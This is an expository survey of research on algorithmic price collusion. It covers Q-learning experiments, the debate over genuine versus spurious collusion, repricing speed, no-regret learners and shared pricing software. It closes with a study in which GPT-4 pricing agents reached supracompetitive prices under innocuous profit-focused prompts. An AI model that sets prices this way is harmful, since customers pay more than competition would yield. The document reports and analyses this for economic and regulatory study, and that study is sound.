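If firms know demand before they set their prices, a busy day makes cheating more tempting. Suppose trade at the two kiosks doubles for one day. Cutting the price that day earns an extra 20 euros instead of 10, but the price war still costs 30 euros on each ordinary day afterwards. The discount factor needed to prevent the cut rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Less patient firms can reduce the temptation by charging less when demand is high, as the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986.

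Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found much the same with Q-learning programs. Patient programs, which gave future profit a lot of weight, charged more when demand was high than when it was low, while impatient ones did the reverse. Impatient programs without a memory of past prices always settled on the competitive price, as one would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices high. But patient programs could still charge more during high demand without that memory, which is harder to explain by punishment.

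Ye also reports that Calvano and colleagues extended their experiment in 2021 to a market where demand changed in ways the firms could not observe. The programs still learned to collude, even though a firm that sold less than usual couldn't be sure whether its rival had cheated.

Uncertain costs seem to disrupt collusion more. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero adds them to Klein's game of alternating moves. The programs still reached stable prices or Edgeworth cycles when uncertainty was modest, but produced only price wars when it was high. Even then, their profits remained above the competitive level.

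### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' most important reservation is how long the programs take to learn. They deliberately used programs that learn slowly and ran them for as long as necessary. They note that hundreds of thousands of periods would take years even if each lasted only a few minutes. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average price on Amazon was changing every ten minutes by 2018. 850,000 periods would take about 16 years at that rate, and about 97 years at one change an hour.

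*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes part of the delay to exploration. A rival that chooses prices at random can't punish anyone, so the best response to it is never collusive. The programs therefore can't learn to collude until much of the exploration is over, and exploration fades slowly because each of the thousands of cells needs many visits. Profits began to rise long before the programs settled, but the early gains were modest.

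*Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of these simulations, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods from now counts for less than 1 per cent of profit today. An owner with those preferences would not wait 850,000 periods for the program to learn. Real owners are far more patient than that if a period lasts ten minutes, but when Klein gave his programs a discount factor much closer to 1, they stopped learning properly.

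Firms could shorten the wait by training their programs in a simulation first, but this may not work well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain initially fell to about 20 per cent. A better learning method may help more. Q-learning updates one cell at a time, so trying a price of 1.74 doesn't change its estimate for 1.78. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested more advanced programs in the same market. In some runs, the programs reached collusive prices much faster, with each playing a best response to the other.

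## Learned punishment or failure to learn competition

Suppose the two kiosks' pricing programs have settled at 3 euros. Kiosk A's program may keep its price there because it has learned that cutting to 2 euros starts a price war. Or it may have tried 2 euros mostly on days when B was also charging 2, and so never learned that undercutting B's 3 euros would raise its profit. Customers pay 3 euros either way. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion *genuine* when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high price, and *spurious* when the programs are missing a chance to earn more. Researchers still disagree about which kind the original Q-learning experiment produced.

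### The case for genuine collusion

In the original experiment, removing the programs' memory or the weight they gave future profit eliminated most of the profit gain, as expected if threats were keeping prices high. In 2023 Calvano and colleagues repeated the test in a market with fiercer competition. Both firms sold the same product at a unit cost of 1, and all customers went to the cheaper firm as long as it charged less than 2. Programs without memory nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when they gave future profit little weight, but they earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when they gave it a lot.

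The same programs did produce spurious collusion when the researchers changed how the programs explored. Under *optimistic initialization*, a program never picks prices at random. All its estimates start far too high, so each price it tries does worse than estimated and it switches to another, until the estimates are realistic. With this method, prices stayed high even among programs that had no memory or gave almost no weight to the future, and a forced price cut brought no punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore regard spurious collusion as mainly a by-product of this method, which a standard textbook advises against when conditions keep changing. This is slightly awkward for their earlier work, in which the method produced almost perfect collusion in one variation.

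Their best evidence from the original experiment comes from comparing sessions. If mistakes were keeping prices high, profits should have been lower in the half of the sessions where each program was playing a best response to the other. But *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a manuscript of the 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, reports an average profit gain of 85.4 per cent in those sessions, against 84.9 per cent overall.

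The program that was forced to cut its price also behaved as the theory of punishment suggests. When it regained control, its rival's last price was still high, and that alone gave it no reason to keep its own price low. It charged a low price anyway, which makes sense if the rival is about to retaliate.

### High prices without threats

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that simulated battery owners also kept prices high, which they attribute to too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting early may never correct an underestimate of what a price cut would earn. In later work with a third author, they found that more sophisticated programs moved towards competitive prices.

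Chica, Guo and Lerman (*Learning to Charge More*, 2026) proved that this can happen to Q-learning programs with memory. Suppose both kiosks' tables start with zeros and both programs happen to charge 3 euros for the first few days. Each now has a positive estimate for 3 and still has zero for 2, so each is more likely to choose 3. If chance keeps them both at 3 until they stop exploring, they will charge 3 permanently without ever testing a cut. The researchers calculated a minimum probability for this sequence, but the same argument works equally well for 2 euros. They also describe tables that would make the programs punish price cuts, so one learning rule can lead to either kind of collusion.

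John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied what happens when a program updates only its estimate for the price it just charged, as Q-learning does. In their simulations, programs that learned this way settled on prices well above cost, even when they had no memory or cared only about today's profit. Prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also calculated what every other price would have earned and updated all their estimates together. This calculation requires information about demand. According to Calvano and colleagues, far-sighted programs in these simulations still learned genuine collusion, sustained by threats, when they updated every estimate at once.

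Errors are particularly persistent when both programs make them together. Banchio and Mantegazza show how this happens in a small investment game. Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and may put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and they split it equally whether or not both contributed. With *g* at 1.8, they end up with these amounts in dollars, Alice's first:

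| | Bob invests | Bob keeps his money |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | 3.60 and 3.60 | 1.80 and 3.80 |
| **Alice keeps her money** | 3.80 and 1.80 | 2.00 and 2.00 |

Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other player does. Economists call a game with this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the two kiosks are in one too.

Alice and Bob each leave the decision to a program that keeps one running estimate for investing and one for keeping. While both programs are investing, each occasionally tries keeping and earns 3.80, so its estimate for keeping rises. Eventually one of them switches to keeping. The other now earns only 1.80 by investing and soon switches too. Both then earn 2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they choose it in almost every round. They rarely update their estimates for investing, which still mostly reflect the time when both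 were investing. Investing soon has the higher estimate in both programs, and they return to it at nearly the same time. Neither program could have punished the other for switching, because neither stores any record of earlier rounds beyond its two estimates.

More exploration breaks this cycle by keeping the neglected estimate up to date. For programs that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza derive the share of rounds in which they must choose at random to be sure of ending up with the competitive outcome:

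1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

This is about 18 per cent of rounds when *g* is 1.2 and two-thirds when *g* is 1.8. The more the players gain from cooperating, the harder it is for their programs to learn not to cooperate.

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai found high prices with a different family of programs, *bandit algorithms*, which estimate the payoff of each action but cannot respond to a rival's last price. Theirs add a bonus to the estimate for any price they have tried only a few times. Unlike random exploration, this rule can synchronize the two firms' experiments. Each firm then tests a high price while its rival is doing the same, and so overestimates how profitable that price is.

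These results show that high prices do not require threats. They are weaker evidence about the original experiment, because most of the programs that produced them had no memory, and the original programs priced almost competitively when the researchers removed their memory.

### Counting every strategy

In a market with 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs that two programs with memory might learn has 530 digits, so nobody can list them all. In the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel therefore cut the original market down to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. This left each program only 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check all 256 pairs.

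They found that only three strategies form an equilibrium when both firms use them:

| Strategy | Rule | After one firm cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | Always charge the low price | No change, since both prices are already low |
| Grim trigger | Charge the high price only if both firms did so last time | Both prices stay low for good |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Charge the high price if both firms charged the same last time | Both charge the low price once, then return to the high one |

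Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both punish price cuts, so they count as genuine collusion. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41 per cent learned win-stay, lose-shift, about 2 per cent grim trigger and about 4 per cent all defect. The other 53 per cent settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from programs that had not learned a collusive equilibrium. When exploration faded a hundred times more slowly, the share of genuine collusion rose only to 55 per cent.

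These results contradict the claim that Q-learning programs "systematically" learn to collude, but they confirm that many pairs learn to punish, and more often than they learn to compete. Den Boer and colleagues say they have not shown what share of the collusion would be genuine with 15 prices.

Den Boer and colleagues also question the forced price cut as a test. They constructed a pair of strategies that produces the same price war, recovery and loss as in the original experiment without being an equilibrium. Both firms normally charge the high price and earn 0.338 each. If firm 1 cuts its price, it earns 0.030 more in that period. In the next period both firms charge the low price and firm 1 earns 0.115 less than usual, and then both return to the high price. This looks like an effective punishment. But if firm 2 cuts its price instead, firm 1 does nothing. Firm 2 could charge the low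 price forever and earn 0.368 in every period, but its program has not learned to do so.

Forcing firm 2 to make the cut would have exposed this, so the example is less of a problem for researchers who test both firms. It still shows that the price pattern doesn't prove that neither firm could do better. In a more complicated market, a profitable strategy may involve several steps that no single cut would reveal.

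### Whether owners would use these programs

The objection that Q-learning is too slow to matter to a firm applies even to pairs that genuinely collude. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with the original discount factor, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of a firm's total discounted profit. In the first 165 periods the programs chose almost every price at random, so their profits depended on which prices the researchers made available. The average price on the original list was 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47, and choosing from it at random was already profitable. If the list had been centred on the competitive price, the firms would have earned 22 per cent less than they would by competing.

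An owner might also do better with other software. Den Boer and colleagues paired Q-learning with *Exp3*, an established learning rule that chooses prices at random but favours those that have earned more. They used a discount factor of 0.9999, which suits a firm that changes its price daily, and measured profits over the periods that mattered to the owners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, the results for firm 1 and then firm 2 were:

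| | Firm 2 uses Q-learning | Firm 2 uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses Q-learning** | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.26 and 0.62 |
| **Firm 1 uses Exp3** | 0.62 and 0.26 | 0.37 and 0.37 |

The owners now face their own prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by switching to Exp3 but both are worse off once both have switched. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues point out that the original result also requires competitors to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings. They think this much coordination suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

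These objections give more reason to doubt that Q-learning is a practical danger than to doubt algorithmic collusion in general. They would not apply to a faster program that firms had good reasons to buy, and den Boer and colleagues think it should be possible to build one.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained 1,024 pairs of the original programs in the 15-price market, then switched learning off to examine exactly what each program had learned. Their *collusion index* places the average price on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78 and is in line with the original experiment.

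They also reproduced the response to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded in much the same way. In 960 pairs it cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered. A firm defending a profitable arrangement would have little reason to start a price war when its competitor raised its price.

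Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found this response earlier, and Calvano and colleagues had replied that the collusion was still genuine, since a grim trigger strategy also punishes any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. But they admitted it was puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin's other result is harder to explain as defending a cartel. When they shifted the list of prices downwards, the programs punished price rises that started below the competitive price and moved towards it, although such rises would have benefited both firms.

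Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation. Once learning is off, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, all 225 possible pairs of starting prices led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in these markets recover after a cut because they return to the same final price or cycle from any starting point. The original researchers had found nearly the same thing but took it as a sign that their programs could restart cooperation after a disturbance, so the two sides disagree about how to interpret the result, not about the result itself.

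The recovery isn't purely mechanical, however. Prices returned in 99 per cent of trials with trained pairs, taking about 5 periods on average, compared with 70 per cent and 14 periods for pairs with random numbers in their tables. Training builds something that restores high prices quickly, although it does so regardless of what caused the disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each trained program with a scripted rival that played grim trigger and started with the high price. The program only had to keep charging that price to sustain it, but 77 per cent of the programs undercut the rival within four periods and set off a permanent price war. The researchers fitted two handwritten punishing strategies into tables of the same size, so a program's table can hold a sensible rule for such situations, but training hadn't produced one.

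### Whether undercutting would have paid

A threat deters only if ignoring it reduces profit, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The single price cut that the original researchers tested was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the new pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed strategy, allowing for cuts that continue or change as the rival reacts. This plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair contained two of them.

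This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that the average program gave up only 0.2 per cent of its potential profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two figures measure different things. They take the earlier one to cover a single price change in the states the programs normally visit, after which the program returns to its old strategy. Small losses at each step can add up to a large one over a long plan, so both figures could be right. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response to the rival's final strategy, which could also mean the best complete plan. If so, the two results conflict, and differences in training would have to explain why.

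The original programs learned in one continuous market until their strategies had been stable for 100,000 periods. The 1,024 new pairs instead stopped after 2 million periods, whether or not they had settled, and their market restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained another five pairs by the original rules. The single cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Training until strategies stabilise seems to remove much of the missed profit, but not all. Although this comparison bears most directly on the original claim, five pairs are too few to show how much missed profit would remain in a large sample.

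Neither label therefore fully describes the audit's result. The programs respond to a price cut in a way that makes the obvious cut unprofitable, which is part of what economists mean by punishment. But they also miss better ways of undercutting, which is what Calvano and colleagues mean by spurious collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete, which seems fair.

### Meeting a new rival

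A program that has learned a general strategy of rewarding high prices and punishing cuts might be able to use it against a new competitor. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this by swapping partners between trained pairs, with learning turned off and 20 available prices. On average, prices fell to the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with their 15-price programs in 2,000 random matches. The collusion index dropped from 0.669 to 0.134, which means the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53.

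Two firms that both charge 1.53 have a profit gain of about 22 per cent, close to the level of about 20 per cent that the original programs initially fell to when they met new rivals. But Calvano and colleagues had let their programs keep learning, and profits then recovered. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain, and they reached the original level when the researchers switched exploration back on.

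The initial collapse shows that the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner, but it doesn't prove that they had learned no punishments. Suppose one program punishes any departure from 1.78 and its new partner punishes any departure from 1.70. Each will treat the other's normal price as a breach, and they may keep punishing each other indefinitely even though both have learned to collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly addressed this by matching programs whose old pairs had settled at the same price. The index still fell to 0.138, but two programs that settle at the same price can have incompatible ways of returning to it.

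Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to keep prices high after a change of partner, which was to limit each program's input to its own last price. Such a program cannot detect a rival's price cut, so it cannot be punishing the rival for it.

### Why the answer matters for remedies

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about better software. If programs charge high prices because they learn badly, improving them should lower prices, and a regulator might do best to wait or to give firms more information about demand. If they have instead learned effective threats, improving them should help them collude sooner. Asker and colleagues' simulations suggest that both effects are real, since fuller updating made short-sighted programs compete but did not stop patient ones from colluding.

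A ban on retaliation would help only against genuine collusion. Programs that have never learned to undercut could comply fully and keep charging the same prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that authorities can still monitor the outcome even when no effective threat sustains it. This would be difficult because a regulator would need to know the competitive price, which researchers can calculate only because they designed the market.

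Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think enforcement should aim to disrupt the pairs of programs rather than detect threats. New firms could enter the market, or sellers could retrain their programs. The experiments with exchanged partners suggest that this would lower prices at once, whichever explanation is right. The effect would wear off as the programs adapted, which took tens of thousands of periods in the original experiment. If prices changed every ten minutes, 20,000 periods would last about four and a half months, and the regulator would then have to disrupt the pairs again.

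## High prices from fast reactions, commitment and shared software

Splitting up or retraining a pair of pricing programs lowers a high price only if that price depends on what the programs have learned about each other. A price can also stay high because one firm reacts faster than its rival, because an owner has committed to a particular program, or because several rivals buy their software from the same company. None of these causes requires a program to learn to punish a rival.

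### Faster repricing

Suppose kiosk B's owner installs a till that instantly copies any price cut at kiosk A. While both charge 3 euros, each kiosk earns 80 euros a day. If A cuts to 2, B's price drops before any customer has switched, and each earns 50. A's owner has no reason to cut, even if she is closing tomorrow and doesn't care about future profit. The same holds if the till takes half the day to copy the cut. A then earns at a rate of 90 euros a day until B matches and 50 afterwards, for a total of 70, which is still less than 80. The cut raises A's profit that day only if the delay lasts more than three-quarters of the day.

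In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) looked for differences in pricing speed among real sellers, using hourly prices for allergy drugs collected from five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two retailers could change prices at any hour, one changed prices daily, in the early morning, and two did so only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a drug, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for it 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

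Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the fast firm always charges its best response to the slow firm's price. For example, suppose two shops sell products that cost nothing to supply. Each sells 12 units, minus 3 for every euro of its own price, plus 2 for every euro of its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 3 euros in equilibrium and earns 27 euros. If they colluded fully, each would charge 6 euros and earn 36 euros.

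If one shop can now reprice at any moment, its best response is 2 euros plus a third of the slow shop's price, so it adds 33 cents for every euro the slow shop adds. The slow shop therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price, and its best price rises to 3.43 euros. The fast shop charges 3.14. Both earn more than before, and the fast shop gains more, but the slow shop has no reason to catch up, because equal speed would return its earnings to 27.

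The model fits the finding that faster retailers charge lower prices. But the fastest retailers might also charge less because they have lower costs, or customers who compare prices more carefully. Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to their data and estimated that average prices were 5 per cent higher than they would have been with simultaneous pricing. That estimate depends on the model, since nobody has observed the same retailers all repricing at once.

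A fast firm can do much better if it also commits to a rule. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm that reacts quickly and rarely changes its software, facing a rival that cares only about current profit. Applied to the two shops, with an instant reaction, their reasoning gives these results:

| Fast shop's rule | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
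|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simultaneous pricing) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Best response | 3.43 | 3.14 | 27.4 | 29.6 |
| Match the slow shop's price | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Charge 5.80 if the slow shop charges 6.45, otherwise best response | 6.45 | 5.80 | 27.4 | 43.5 |

Under the last rule, the slow shop earns no more than it would under the best-response rule, but it can't do better by refusing. The fast shop earns more than its share of the profit from full collusion, and customers are slightly worse off than if the two shops had colluded.

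These last two rules do punish price cuts, but the owner wrote the punishment into the software, and the slow shop never agreed to anything. It may not even know it has a rival. Suppose it tries small price changes and keeps those that raise its profit. If the rival matches its price, the shop loses one sale instead of three for each extra euro it charges, so its customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. In a later version of the paper, Brown and MacKay report simulations in which a learning rival quickly reached the outcome the fast firm wanted.

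The weak point is the fast shop's commitment. When the slow shop charges 6, the fast one could drop its price to 4 and earn 48 before its rival reacted. It has to give up that profit every time, which is easier if the owner seldom changes the software.

In their earlier paper, Brown and MacKay also let both firms commit to formulas based on each other's prices, and find that simple linear formulas can sustain even the fully collusive price. But careless formulas can push prices absurdly high. Two sellers on Amazon once priced a book about flies by formula, one at 0.9983 times the other's price and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27 per cent, until the book cost nearly 24 million dollars.

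### Two kinds of regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning program by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by following a better rule. How far low regret limits prices depends on which rules the comparison includes.

In a simple example, two sellers with no costs compete for one customer a day, who buys from the cheaper seller and tosses a coin if their prices are equal. Prices are whole euros from 1 to 10. If the sellers competed for only one day, in equilibrium both would charge 1 euro or both would charge 2. If they instead both charge 4 euros on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, each can expect to earn 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 euros in total.

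*External regret* compares this with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. Charging 3 every day would have earned 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and charging 9 every day would also have earned 9, all of it on the third day. No other single price would have earned more, so external regret is zero.

*Swap regret* also considers what a seller would have earned by replacing each price she used with a different one. If she had charged 3 whenever she charged 4, and 9 whenever she charged 10, she would have earned 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 euros, so her swap regret is 6 euros.

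A *no-external-regret learner* is a program whose external regret per day shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its rival does. A *no-swap-regret learner* meets the stricter standard. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, study markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They prove that when two firms have the same costs and demand never rises with price, some pair of no-external-regret learners can keep prices high. In the proof, as in the example, both sellers always charge the same price, and that price is low often enough that no single undercutting price would earn more.

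Two no-swap-regret learners can't do this. A seller who charges the highest price that either still charges regularly never undercuts her rival, so at best she ties and gets half the sales. A slightly lower price would have won all the sales in a tie, and if the rival was cheaper, a lower price would have won some sales instead of none. Charging the highest price therefore builds up swap regret, and the learners have to abandon it. The same argument applies to the next highest price, and so on until prices are within a step or two of cost.

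With only two sellers, both must meet the stricter guarantee of no swap regret to bring prices down, because Maiti and colleagues construct a case in which one no-swap-regret learner and one no-external-regret learner keep prices high together. With three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough. Even among no-external-regret learners, the highest profit they can sustain falls exponentially with the number of firms, and in numerical examples it was negligible beyond five firms.

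The result shows only that high prices are possible. It guarantees each of the two firms only about 3 per cent of the monopoly profit, and the programs in the proof are built to stay synchronised. Maiti and colleagues note that the result doesn't establish what any particular no-external-regret learner will do.

Many standard programs of this kind are *mean-based*: they rarely choose a price that would have done clearly worse than another against the rival's past prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that two such programs end up at competitive prices. But with 20 possible prices, the proof guarantees this only after more than 10⁷⁰ rounds, though the programs may well reach competitive prices much sooner.

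### Committing to a learner

High prices can return if only one seller uses a no-regret learner. In the main result of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, one firm installs such a learner and leaves it running, and the other then chooses the software that earns it the most.

In the one-customer market, suppose seller A has installed the learner, while seller B's program picks a random price from 1 to 10 each day, regardless of what A does. A's program learns that its best price is 5, which is lower than B's price half the time and equal to it a tenth of the time, for an average of 2.75 euros a day. B sells mostly when its price is below 5, and averages 1.25 euros a day. The customer pays 4 euros on average, although the competitive price is 1 or 2. Both sellers earn more than in the one-day equilibrium, where each could expect at most 1 euro.

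B sells nothing on the days when it charges more than 5, but those days make it worthwhile for A to charge as much as 5. If B instead charged 4 every day, it would do very well until A's program learned to charge 3, and then earn nothing.

B can improve on this by choosing some prices more often than others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best fixed mixture for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Each seller earned about 37 per cent of the monopoly revenue, and the average price was about 74 per cent of the monopoly price. They prove a much weaker general result, that uniformly random pricing guarantees B only about 1 per cent of the monopoly revenue.

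If A uses a no-swap-regret learner and B uses nearly the best mixture, neither owner could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other program. This pair doesn't fit the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion, because B's prices don't depend on anything A does, so B can't be punishing A, and neither owner is missing a chance to earn more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

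A's program reacts to B, and B keeps its prices high partly because A would undercut a steady low price. A's program undercuts because doing so raises its profit immediately, and it would do the same to any rival. A ban on retaliation could stop this only by prohibiting ordinary competition.

The result assumes two sellers and a fixed number of customers who buy at any price up to the maximum. It also assumes that both sellers can see each other's pricing well enough to calculate what every price would have earned. The result also holds in a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, if customers are sensitive enough to price. It fails if B's owner also installs a no-swap-regret learner, but she has no incentive to do that.

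### Choosing the software

The two owners who had to choose between Q-learning and Exp3 were playing a game in which the actions are programs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a large version of this game. Each of two owners chose a Q-learning program's learning rate, exploration rate and weight on future profit, with ten options for each setting. The study ran all one million pairs of choices 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and measured average profit over the whole run, including the early mistakes.

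In the only equilibrium, both owners chose the same settings, and prices were noisy but only slightly above the competitive level. The settings that produced highly collusive prices differed between the two programs, and at least one owner could have earned more by changing her settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require the owners to choose settings jointly, and regard this as explicit collusion.

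This is good evidence that competing owners won't settle on the settings used in the best-known experiments. But it doesn't show that competing owners will always end up with low prices, because the equilibrium depends on which programs they can choose. Every program on this list was a Q-learner that explored at most half the time, so no owner could choose to price entirely at random, as seller B did. If owners have that option, the pair in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* is also an equilibrium, with much higher prices.

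The owners also need to know their rivals' pricing rules. In Lamba and Zhuk's *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), sellers periodically revise rules that respond only to the prevailing prices. A seller can work out a rival's rule by trying each of her possible prices once and seeing what price the rival sets in response. That wouldn't work if the rival's program kept learning, or if it also responded to stock levels or the time of day.

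An owner might avoid the problem by letting someone else choose the program's settings. Carissimo and colleagues point out that online platforms increasingly offer pricing programs to their sellers, and a platform that supplies two competing sellers can choose the settings for both.

### Rivals with the same supplier

In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington (2024) works out what happens to prices when a company sells pricing software to several competitors and wants to earn as much as it can from those sales. His model has a very large number of similar firms and changing demand. Only the supplier's software can follow these changes, so a firm without it has to charge the same price in busy and quiet periods.

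If the firms have agreed that either all or none of them will adopt the software, the supplier does best by maximizing their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. If each firm decides alone, it will pay only for the extra profit it earns by using the software, given that its rivals continue to use it.

Suppose that average demand is the same as for the two shops, with the other firms' average price in place of the single rival's. If nearly every firm uses the software and it charges 6, each of them earns 36. But a firm without it could charge 4 and earn 48, so nobody would pay for it. The supplier therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level of 3, where undercutting gains nothing, and makes its money from the software's ability to follow demand. Harrington's formulas give these average prices:

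| Share of firms using the software | Users, if they coordinated | Other firms, if the users coordinated | All firms, if each decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 3.79 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 4.57 | 3.43 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 6.00 | – | 3.00 |

Even without coordination, the software makes prices rise and fall with demand as strongly as a cartel would. In this example, when every firm uses it, prices respond twice as strongly as they would if each firm had designed its own software. Customers who have to buy at busy times pay more, although the average price is unchanged.

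The firms might not need to talk to one another to coordinate. The supplier could offer a contract that takes effect only if enough competitors sign it, or charge a fee that falls as more of them join. Tenants suing the American company RealPage claim that landlords who used its rental software had an unlawful agreement.

Harrington proposes to test for such an agreement by checking whether the average price charged by the software's users rises with the share of firms that use it, over time or across separate markets. He considers this more reliable than checking whether users charge more than other firms, because users might have lower costs. He discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotels' use of such software retained him after he began the study.

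The test can still mislead. If firms with high costs adopt the software first, the average price among users may fall as others join, which could hide an agreement. If the data come mostly from busy periods, prices will rise with adoption even when every firm decided alone, because the software responds more strongly to demand as more firms use it. A supplier that knew about the test could also design its software to pass, but Harrington argues that it would then earn a lower fee because the software would be less profitable.

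Harrington also assumes that firms are identical, but real rivals may disagree about whether to share software. In a model in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), as customers' preference for one firm grows, that firm benefits more from using the same algorithm as its competitor, because it keeps its customers when prices are similar. The less popular firm increasingly prefers a different algorithm, which gives it more chances to undercut its rival.

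A more serious problem is that the software in Harrington's model responds only to demand. Software that also matched rivals' price cuts within minutes could make those cuts less profitable as more firms installed it. Prices would then rise with adoption even if every firm had bought the software independently, so a court that relied on the test could find an agreement where there was none.

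## Pricing by language model agents

A seller can automate her prices with a general-purpose *large language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, instead of specialised pricing software. She sends the model a *prompt* containing instructions in ordinary English and a record of recent prices, sales and profits. The model returns a price, and a simple program posts it, adds the day's results to the record and sends the next prompt. Because the model has no memory between requests, it usually also writes notes, which the program includes in the next prompt.

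A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets and has to try each price many times in each situation. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition, and can choose a reasonable price after seeing a few results. It adapts because the record and the notes change, while the model itself stays the same. Its speed largely removes the objection that programs take too long to learn high prices. At one price change every ten minutes, the 300 periods of the best-known experiment with language models would take about two days, compared with 16 years for the original Q-learning programs.

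### GPT-4 in the Q-learning market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran that experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They used the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Before letting agents compete, they tested five models as the only seller, because a model that can't price well alone would be little use against a rival. GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 periods in all three of its runs, and none of the other models did so in any run. In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them.

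In the main experiment, two firms competed, and each had its own GPT-4 agent to set its prices. Each agent received its firm's unit cost, the most any customer would pay, its own notes, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It did not receive the demand formula or any hint that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and the prompt did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

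Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt also included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

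Each version ran 21 times, and results were averaged over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55 per cent. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. When asked whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials, so the undercutting prompt didn't work by telling them something new. A seller could easily write either prompt without thinking of collusion.

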